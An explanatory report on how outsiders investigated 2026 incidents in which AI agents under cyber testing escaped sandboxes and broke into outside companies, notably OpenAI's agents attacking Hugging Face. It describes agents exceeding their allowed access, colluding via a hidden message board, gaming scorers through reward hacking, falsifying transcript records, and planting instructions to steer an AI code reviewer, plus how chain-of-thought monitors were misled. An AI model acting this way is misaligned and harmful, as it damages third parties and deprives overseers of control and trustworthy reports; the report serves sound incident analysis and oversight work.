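# Investigating AI developers and evaluators after AI agents cause security incidents: disclosure duties and access to records

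## The incidents of 2026 and what investigators had to find out

An AI incident investigation examines what an AI system did, why it did it, and how the people in charge of it behaved. Such investigations became a practical matter in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. No person had ordered the attacks, and most of the evidence was on the servers of the companies whose models had carried them out. Outsiders have since tried to learn what happened by reading the companies' own reports, examining stored records, sending researchers onto the premises and writing official letters that demand documents.

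### Agents, sandboxes and transcripts

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop with tools that let it act on computers. In each turn of the loop, the model reads its task and everything that has happened so far, then writes out some reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. It then makes a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command or fetch a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the loop starts again. The transcript is the stored record of the whole run, including the task, the reasoning, and every tool call and result. Transcripts can be very long. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 assessment that a single run in its own cases took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human turn in the middle.

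A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from the internet and other systems. It is seldom fully sealed, because an agent can't do much without tools. In its technical report on the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI describes a research environment that gave each run its own isolated computer, with a command line, a browser and a way to install software, and that controlled the network separately. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others needed limited access. An investigator therefore has to look up, run by run, even whether an agent should have been online.

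The agents were taking cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can find and use security flaws. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common form, the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers give the model a fictional scenario, hide secret information (the "flag") on another machine, and tell the model to break in and fetch it by any method it can find. Anthropic has run cyber evaluations since February 2025, starting with 40 capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI's agents were working on the ExploitGym benchmark.

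Both companies switch off safeguards for these tests to learn what the model could do without them, which determines how much protection the released product needs. A released model sits behind classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. With the classifiers on, a cyber evaluation would largely measure the blocking. In the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, the company had removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring, but the models still had their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes tests. With or without that training, safety during the tests depends mostly on the sandbox, and Anthropic concedes that testing without safeguards is safe only if the containment works.

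### What happened, and how it came out

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion into its servers on its own. Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, reported for CNN that the company had contacted law enforcement before it learned that the intrusion came from an OpenAI test. OpenAI later said that its agents had also got into accounts at four other services, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

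OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, where it found three cases. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August, while assembling transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic found a fourth case in a batch that its search had missed. Infosecurity Magazine dates the announcement to 9 September. All four happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that designs and runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. Irregular was also running the test in which a Meta model broke into another company, and it told CNN that the fault was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

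The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the date of the institute's report and notes that the model was deliberately given internet access in this test.

A case from outside the large AI developers followed in the autumn. WorkOS, which sells software infrastructure to developers, found that someone had been extracting customer records from an internal sales tool. A security researcher then came forward and said that an agent had left its sandbox during benchmark tests. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), which relays the company's security bulletin.

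| Who ran the agents | Whose systems they reached | When it happened | When it became public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model) | Hugging Face; accounts at four other services | Hugging Face break-in 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI; MeriTalk |
| Anthropic, in an Irregular test (Claude Opus 4.7) | A company that shared a name with the fictional target | Between April and July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
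| Anthropic, in an Irregular test (Claude Mythos 5) | 15 systems that ran a malicious package, one of them a security company's | Between April and July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, in an Irregular test (internal research model) | One company's internet-facing application | Between April and July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, in an Irregular test (early Claude Opus 4.6) | Unnamed third parties | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic; Infosecurity Magazine |
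| UK AI Security Institute (Claude Mythos 5) | Systems on the live internet | Before 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Meta, in an Irregular test (Muse Spark) | An unnamed company | Before 5 August 2026 | 5 August 2026 | Gold |
| An outside security researcher | WorkOS customer records | 25–30 October 2026 | 2 November (breach), 6 November (agent's role) | Bot Mutiny |

Two more cases belong to the same year, one involving Google and one the Australian Medicare portal.

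The agents got online in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out through a previously unknown software flaw. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, somebody had left a connection open by mistake, and in the British test the connection was deliberate. The eight incidents in the table were therefore not all escapes, and an inquiry that suits one may miss what matters in another.

The table includes only incidents that somebody looked for, found and chose to publish. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems, had documented 44 earlier incidents in a May 2026 report, before any of this became news. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes them as cases in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by leaving sandboxes and some by fabricating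 results. Few of them would count as a break-in at another company, but they make it likely that the table undercounts incidents.

### How these cases differ from an ordinary breach

In an ordinary breach, investigators start without knowing who the attacker is. They trace evidence on the victim's machines to a person or group and infer the motive from what was taken. The use of AI does not change this by itself. In November 2026, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents to find and exploit software flaws without human help, and had attacked French media, entertainment and education websites (Інше ТВ, *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку*, 2026, citing Politico). Because the hackers were using the agents deliberately, the natural questions are still who the hackers were and how to stop them.

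When a developer's own model is the attacker, the developer can identify it exactly and can restart it from a recorded point in the incident to see whether it acts the same way again. The developer also has a written record of the model's reasoning. By contrast, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, because reporting to them is voluntary.

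That written reasoning is unusual evidence, and it can mislead investigators. In July Anthropic attributed its first three cases mainly to the models mistaking real systems for part of a simulation, because the models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. In September it withdrew much of this explanation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards the simulation explanation despite considerable contrary evidence, and that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own words. The record of actions can also be unreliable. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR; Ryan Greenblatt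 is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

These incidents probably differ most from ordinary breaches in who holds the evidence. In an ordinary breach, the victim holds much of it and has good reason to share it with the police. Hugging Face had some evidence of its own, and in its forensic analysis it counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Its chief executive suspected that a leading AI developer was behind them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*. But Hugging Face could not see the task the agents had been given or the reasoning they had written. WorkOS was in a worse position, because its explanation depends on a researcher having decided to admit responsibility.

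Outside investigators have to ask the company under examination for the rest of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues received over a thousand unredacted transcripts from OpenAI, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Others have received less. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September that the company had failed to release the logs he had asked for and had not fully answered a majority of his questions. One of those questions was how many times in the past year an internally deployed Anthropic model had acted outside its authorised container, which no one outside the company can work out.

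### The questions an inquiry must answer

About a week after OpenAI's disclosure METR published a list of what a proper investigation should cover. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, sent OpenAI a longer and angrier list on 9 September. METR's list is mostly about the model and Hawley's is largely about the company. Put together they come to five questions:

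1. What did the agents do, and to whom?
2. Why did they do it?
3. Who at the company knew what, and when?
4. Which safeguards and which management decisions failed?
5. Does the remedy deal with the cause?

Investigators can in principle establish what the agents did from the transcripts, but there is too much material to read in full. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, each of which should have been working alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators have to sample the transcripts or have another model read them, and what they find depends on how well they search. METR also wants to know what the agents would have been willing to do in slightly different circumstances, which investigators can't determine from transcripts of the actual events.

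The disagreements are about why the models acted as they did. "Motive" is a loose word for what investigators are trying to find, which is the considerations that steered a model's actions and the training or test conditions that made those considerations influential. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a bad action alone does not show misalignment, meaning that the model knowingly worked against its developer's intent, because the model may have acted for benign reasons. The distinction matters in practice because a simple filter may be enough to prevent a repeat if the model was merely confused, but a model that was deliberately subverting its instructions will find a way around the filter.

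In two prominent cases, a few weeks of further work changed the first explanation of why AI agents acted as they did. Wijk and colleagues concluded that many of OpenAI's agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have gone into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early reports had said they were after the answers to their test. The other case is Anthropic's reversal in September. A company's statement in the first days after an incident is useful for its facts but much less reliable about motive.

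Transcripts of agents cannot show which people knew what, or when. Hawley's letter asserts that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. OpenAI records that its on-call staff investigated an alert in late June and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. It also maintains that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the communication between agents meant. Both accounts could be true, because "OpenAI knew" may mean that one engineer saw an alert or that an executive understood the danger and carried on. Only internal messages and interviews could show which it was.

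Responsibility for failed safeguards is harder to establish when two organisations share a test. Anthropic attributed its open internet connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Meta, describing what Irregular says was the same fault, called it "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Investigators who see only one side's instructions and logs will struggle to choose between these accounts. Anthropic did name precautions that both sides had neglected, including checking every path to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs while they ran.

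Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, told Daily Sabah in July that laboratories and government testers lacked the means to contain such an event, monitor it and warn the people it affects.

A plausible fix can fail for reasons that only testing reveals. When Anthropic ran new monitoring software over its old incidents, the monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them, too, to conclude that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour. METR would also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, which better monitoring would not correct.

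METR thinks a full inquiry of this kind could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks. At OpenAI, the three researchers had six days on site. Their remit excluded the company's own investigation and its planned fixes, so they could not report on who at OpenAI had known what or whether the fixes would work.

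## What developers' own incident reports show

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August 2026, 44 days after the intrusion ended. The report is the main public evidence of who at the company knew what. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, an article for Fortune, that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Hugging Face's records start on 9 July. The first warnings reached OpenAI's staff in May and June, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of those weeks.

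Readers can still test the report by comparing it with OpenAI's other statements and with what Hugging Face recorded, and by checking whether it contradicts itself.

### From the first note to the public statement

On 8 May an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that required files stored online, but the agent had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get the files through an internal server that supplied software packages, one of the few systems it could reach. It failed, but it wrote a file to the server while trying. Four days later an agent in another training run, missing a different file, left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. From 13 May more agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to the server, so they didn't have to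 break into anything.

OpenAI calls the result a message board. The dates in the table come from its technical report. The last column shows the number of days until 20 July, when the company linked its own agents to the break-in.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI reports its staff did | Days to the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another | No reported action | 69–68 |
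| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team sees disallowed access and message-board activity | No reported action | 55 |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raises an alert | Traced it to a cyber evaluation and the message board; advised that the run did not need to stop | 23 |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders find that agents had administrator control of the package server | Took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked credentials | 15 |
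| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | Had rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaws | 13 |
| 8–13 July | Agents get back online and break into Hugging Face | No reported action | 12–7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert points to odd activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the evaluation runs | 1 |
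| 20 July | Stolen credentials match in the two companies' investigations | Informed Hugging Face; blocked the evaluation entirely | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI's role becomes public | Published a first statement | – |

OpenAI thus needed 55 days from the late-May observation, and 23 days from the June alert, to understand what its agents had done. Whether staff could have prevented the attack depends on an earlier date, 11 July, when agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server. That was 46 days after the late-May observation and 14 days after the June alert.

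The start date of the count is slightly uncertain because OpenAI says only that the team's observation came "around the same time" as 26 May. In its table of key events, OpenAI also lists a file that agents wrote to the package server on 20 April, 18 days before the narrative begins, but does not say whether anyone noticed it at the time.

### The missed warnings

The technical report covers the late-May observation in one sentence. OpenAI does not identify the team that made it or say whether that team told anyone. This is a serious gap because OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison took the date from a video of OpenAI staff speaking at the Black Hat security conference in early August. The model appears to be the unreleased research model that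 later led the attack.

If so, one team had seen the message board about two weeks before that model's training began. OpenAI confirms that the model trained while the board and the route to the internet were open. On 8 July, agents running the model built a replacement board within a day or so of the evaluations restarting. Closing the original board in May might not have prevented this, since models can find such channels on their own, but the model would have had several fewer weeks of practice.

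By 27 June, staff responding to an alert about a scan of the internal network had worked out that agents in a cyber evaluation were using the package server both as a message board and as a way to move around. These were the main elements of the later attack, but the responders advised that the run could continue. They may have thought the alert was normal because a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce hacking, but OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. It also doesn't say whether they knew that agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before.

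The agents continued until the server crashed on 4 July. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts that could run commands. They fixed what they found, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and let evaluations restart on 7 July. OpenAI's on-call staff had identified the message board eight days before, but by the company's account the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand it. They were apparently repairing one compromised server without dealing with the agents, which had been teaching one another how to compromise it. The agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

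OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack while investigating a separate incident, in which agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from that incident by accounts tied to the package server. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while cleaning up its own break-in, and had seen the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its evidence. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI would have made the connection when it did if the agents had not attacked its own systems that weekend.

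Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents gained administrator control of the machine running the package server and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

### What the report explains

OpenAI is fairly open about which controls failed. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could all reach shared services that did, and many used the same login. The safeguards OpenAI uses for its released products were off. The company already ran monitors that read the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI claims its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

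That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the investigation, and a detector tuned on an incident will do well on that same incident. Paging the security team also helps only if someone acts on the page. The June alert reached staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

OpenAI also reviewed the reinforcement learning runs behind the research model and published what it found, though it had little to gain from doing so. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, which makes whatever it did more likely next time. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received full credit. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp through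 an interface that couldn't set one, so it gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. OpenAI concedes that rewarding such behavior can reinforce a habit of probing and exploiting the surroundings.

OpenAI backs this with measurements from one training run. Agents probed outside their permitted bounds more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious ones, such as those passing data to agents on other tasks, rose sharply. The probing figures cover only part of that run, and OpenAI chose which run to show, so outsiders can't tell how typical the pattern is. In its companion post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

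Difficult tasks were another cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the ExploitGym benchmark, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That is about four times the share expected if agents had brought up tasks at random. OpenAI cannot use these figures to separate the effect of a task being impossible from the effect of time spent on it. Agents presumably worked longest on the tasks they couldn't solve, and OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board.

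OpenAI calls this an outlier, a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. "Rare" is hard to accept given the company's own evidence that more than a fifth of the benchmark's tasks had never been solved, that it had deliberately trained the model to be persistent, and that agents had been exchanging notes for two months.

The action plan covers security, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. In its most concrete promise, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after monitors surface worrying behaviour. If the people on call can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. The pause rule directly addresses the June failure, since it shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop a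 run to those who want to continue it. The state of the other measures is less clear, because OpenAI's list of "Changes made" includes several it was still developing, among them the tool for halting evaluations across the company and the rules for when staff must escalate.

### Hugging Face's account as a check

Hugging Face described the break-in publicly four days before OpenAI told it where the attack had come from. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, and that it did not know which model the system used. Its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. When staff tried to analyse the attacker's logs with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked them, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish the victim from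 an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on their own machines.

Hugging Face then published a much more detailed timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the timeline's summary. The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face counted took place from 9 to 13 July, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They span four and a half days because they include the agents' preparations on an outside server. The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems took only about the last two and a half days.

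This account is valuable because the logs behind it did not come from OpenAI. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that outside server and matched them with its own platform's logs. The two companies' dates are consistent. Hugging Face's first recorded action is at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and OpenAI's table shows agents sharing a way into the same outside server about an hour later. The matching credentials and storage account link the two records even more firmly. There is therefore evidence beyond OpenAI's word that its agents did this, over those days and by roughly that route.

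On other points, the agreement between the two companies' accounts is weaker evidence. Hugging Face cites OpenAI's post for how the agents escaped from the sandbox, and OpenAI contributed to the timeline. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the test solutions. OpenAI first gave the same explanation, which the outside researchers later revised. Hugging Face had only the agents' actions to go on, so it could see which files they went for but had to guess why.

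The two accounts also describe the damage differently. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cyber benchmarks, along with operational records of search queries. OpenAI's later report adds that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The accounts are compatible, since the first concerns customers and the second mostly the company's internal systems, but someone who had read only the first would have thought the damage less serious. As a victim, Hugging Face had its own reputation to protect, and by late July it was also working closely with OpenAI, which had given it special access to its models for security work. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had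 asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences.

Hugging Face's evidence shows that its own security team stopped the attack. The last action it recorded in the attack was on 13 July, after the team had cut network access. OpenAI did not begin shutting down the evaluation until six days later.

### What OpenAI left out

The technical report identifies no individual decision-maker. OpenAI refers to "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders responsible for incident detection and response". There may be good reasons not to name a junior engineer who misjudged an alert on a Saturday, but the report also doesn't say what the on-call staff understood the alert to mean, whether anyone argued for stopping, who approved the restart on 7 July or what they had been told. Readers can't tell from the report whether haste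 played a part.

OpenAI acknowledges part of this gap. It says the report is about technical lessons and that the company is "separately continuing to review" how it responds to alignment incidents during training and evaluation. That review covers the decisions of May, June and July. OpenAI did not say when it would finish the review or whether it would publish the result.

The company also used two different wordings on the same day. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, it wrote that they "should have triggered an earlier response", which admits a mistake, and added that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings contributed to the incident. Forlini quoted the milder sentence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quoted it too, but concluded that OpenAI had "missed and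 failed to act on" several warnings.

Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. The Next Web titled its article *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI had conceded only that they could have led to an earlier response. The article also says OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online. OpenAI wrote only that a team had observed some disallowed internet access, which could have looked like the result of a wrong setting. The evidence better supports the article's judgment that the rewards for exploitation were the most uncomfortable finding.

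Forlini noted that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, the instructions its researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates that developers can use as they are or rewrite. Without the prompt, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether its wording encouraged the agents to try anything or set limits that they ignored. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about the prompt. Forlini also found the report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. The report does include one short message, the request for a missing file from May, and an invented example of another.

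The companion post includes some of what the agents wrote. One agent paused after noting that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on as if it now had permission. A few agents read the board, wrote that this was clearly hacking, and declined to take part. So the agents sometimes identified the problem plainly in their reasoning, which supports OpenAI's case for monitoring that reasoning. However, OpenAI chose these excerpts and did not say how many agents hesitated or refused.

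### How far a company's word goes

Statements that damage the company making them are the easiest to believe. Outsiders had no way to learn of the late-May observation or the decision of 27 June, and it is hard to see why OpenAI would invent them. Neither is in the timeline that Willison drew from the Black Hat talk, though he may have left something out, or OpenAI may not yet have pieced the events together. Staff missed at least these warnings and may have missed others, since a company's report on its own records can't by itself show that the company found everything.

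OpenAI's earlier statements show why the difference matters. In the first, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI later said that, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, its team discovered a separate attack on OpenAI's research systems. Most people would take the first statement to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. That statement also called the more capable of the two models "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. Some legal duties may depend on that distinction.

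Critics noticed the tone of the first statement at once. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. In response to early calls for more detail, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report for everyone. OpenAI published the report within about five weeks, and it is much franker than the first statement.

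The external advisers add less assurance than it may seem. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it also lists the firm among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers. CrowdStrike may well have done the work thoroughly, but the public has seen only OpenAI's description of it, without a list of the findings the firm checked. The committee that oversaw the review belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it may be independent of management but not of OpenAI.

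The Next Web reported that Delangue wants the law to require companies to publish the agents' traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publishing them would supply the missing prompt and let outsiders check OpenAI's account of the agents. It would not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, because the traces would not include any discussion between staff.

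## Searching and replaying stored transcripts

Stored transcripts help an investigation only if someone reads them. Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but otherwise generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. One of its models broke into a third party's computer in January, and nobody noticed for about seven months.

Investigators can learn more from stored transcripts by searching them for missed incidents or by replaying a known incident many times. Anthropic tried both in 2026, and the replays were a major reason it changed its diagnosis in September.

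### The July search

Anthropic began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Four runs of one test had attacked the same company, so the three incidents involved six runs, and about one run in 23,500 contained a break-in. To search that quickly, the company used what it later called an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides what to look for and which records to open. This method is fast, but it doesn't guarantee that every transcript gets the same scrutiny.

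This search missed the batch of transcripts that Anthropic found in August. That batch came from runs that had also been online, and it included the January break-in. Anthropic later reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target in that run, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the quit command from working. It then got into a third party's machine, took administrator control and read one person's personal information.

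Missing this case affected the date and cause that Anthropic gave in July, as well as the count. Anthropic had dated its earliest incidents to April and blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with its partner. The January case was three months older and also involved a fault in Anthropic's own software. The July search may have missed it because Anthropic chose runs that it believed could have been online, and the incidents had happened because it was wrong about which runs were online. Anthropic, however, blames only the agentic search.

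### What a two-stage filter can miss

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included all of its Frontier Red Team's transcripts, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, reinforcement learning runs and the logs of helper agents. A filter first flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access in the text, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

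Claude never reviewed the other 472 million transcripts, so the reassuring result depends on how rarely the first filter drops one that contains a real incident. Anthropic has not published the real rates, but suppose for illustration that the filter passes 90% of the transcripts that contain real incidents, and Claude recognises 80% of those. Together they find 72%. A perfect reviewer in the second stage would raise that only to 90%, because the filter would already have dropped the other 10%.

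Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the scan works. A search that catches half of all incidents would still catch all four of these one time in sixteen. The evidence is even weaker because the four are not a random sample. They all happened in the same partner's test environments, through the same kind of mistake, and Anthropic knew about them when it ran the wider scan.

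Spot checks don't help much with events this rare. If staff read 10,000 of the discarded transcripts at random and found no incidents, about 140,000 of the 472 million could still contain one, at the usual 95% confidence limit. A more informative test would be to plant altered transcripts containing other kinds of incident and count how many reach the end of the search without being discarded. Anthropic reports no such test.

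The first filter is probably weakest at catching harm that stays inside a company, because an agent can damage internal systems without any public address appearing in its transcript. OpenAI's agents spent weeks on an internal package server before they attacked anyone outside, and a filter like Anthropic's could have missed some of those runs.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the institute found its own incident after its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Network logs don't depend on what an agent writes, so a search that starts from them would miss different incidents than one that starts from transcripts.

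"Similar or worse" does not rule out milder cases, and some exist. In August, Anthropic described a separate review of its recent internal evaluations of pre-release models. In tests run inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach something forbidden. It did find that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, though none of these had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

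The second stage has a different weakness, because Claude was reviewing transcripts written by Claude. Mythos 5's reasoning had misled the Anthropic monitor, which flagged only about 1% of that model's actions, but about 50% once the company removed the chain of thought. Hiding the reasoning doesn't always help, though. In the internal research model's case, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had eventually put the harm into words, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions and results alone. The reviewer in the big scan did pick out all four incidents, but it is hard to say how it would do on other transcripts.

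An agent may also write text meant to influence an AI that reads it. In October, Anthropic published an analysis of AISI's incident, in which Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a developer unconnected with the test and used fake accounts to press for its approval. Anthropic also reviewed eight other runs from the same test in which the model had overstepped its limits. In five of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to insert instructions to steer the reviewer. These instructions were meant for a code reviewer, but a model searching the transcripts later would read them too.

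Closer reading also changed Anthropic's account of some basic facts. In July, the company reported that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. By September, it was also reporting that the model had deleted a user account and copied users' chat histories. Anthropic made two mistakes in the September assessment, which it corrected a day later. It had overstated how many neighbouring systems the internal research model got into, which was one rather than several, and how long the malicious package stayed online. The July report had been about right on both points. These errors concerned seven runs that the company had good reason to read carefully.

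### Restarting a run from a decision point

Within a run of a language model, only the text of the transcript carries over from one turn to the next. Investigators can therefore cut a transcript off just before an important decision and have the same model continue it repeatedly. The continuations differ because the model's output is partly random, and the share that repeat the harmful act estimates how likely the act was at that moment. Investigators can also alter one thing in the text, such as adding a warning, and see whether the share changes. This partly answers METR's question about what agents would do in slightly different circumstances.

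Continuing a replay beyond a single action requires simulated results, because each tool call needs a result and nobody can attack the real company again. Anthropic had another Claude model generate these results and used other models to grade the replays. Its researchers designed the graders and read flagged outputs, but they could not check everything by hand. The company has more confidence in comparisons between versions of a transcript than in any single percentage, since an error in the grader should affect both versions equally.

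| Model and starting point | What the researchers changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing a malicious package | Added signs that the internet was real | Carried on about 45% of the time, with or without them |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating flatly that the host was on the public internet | Never published by the original route; looked for a simulated route in 22% |
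| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | Nothing | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal research model, same point | Replaced the company's name with a fictitious one | Never stopped |
| Opus 4.7, on finding a real company | Added a record showing a business several years old | Acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% before |
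| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, almost always by reading only |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | Never acted against it |

The first row weakened Anthropic's July explanation the most. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it took them for a simulation, evidence that they were real should have made it less likely to continue. With that evidence, the model acknowledged in 88% of the replays that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it continued the attack about as often as before. Only a flat statement of fact stopped the original plan.

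Opus 4.7, by contrast, already described the company as real in its reasoning, so more proof of that made no difference. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, the model conceded every time that it had none. A clear statement about authorisation would probably have prevented this incident, while making the environment look more real or more fake would not have helped.

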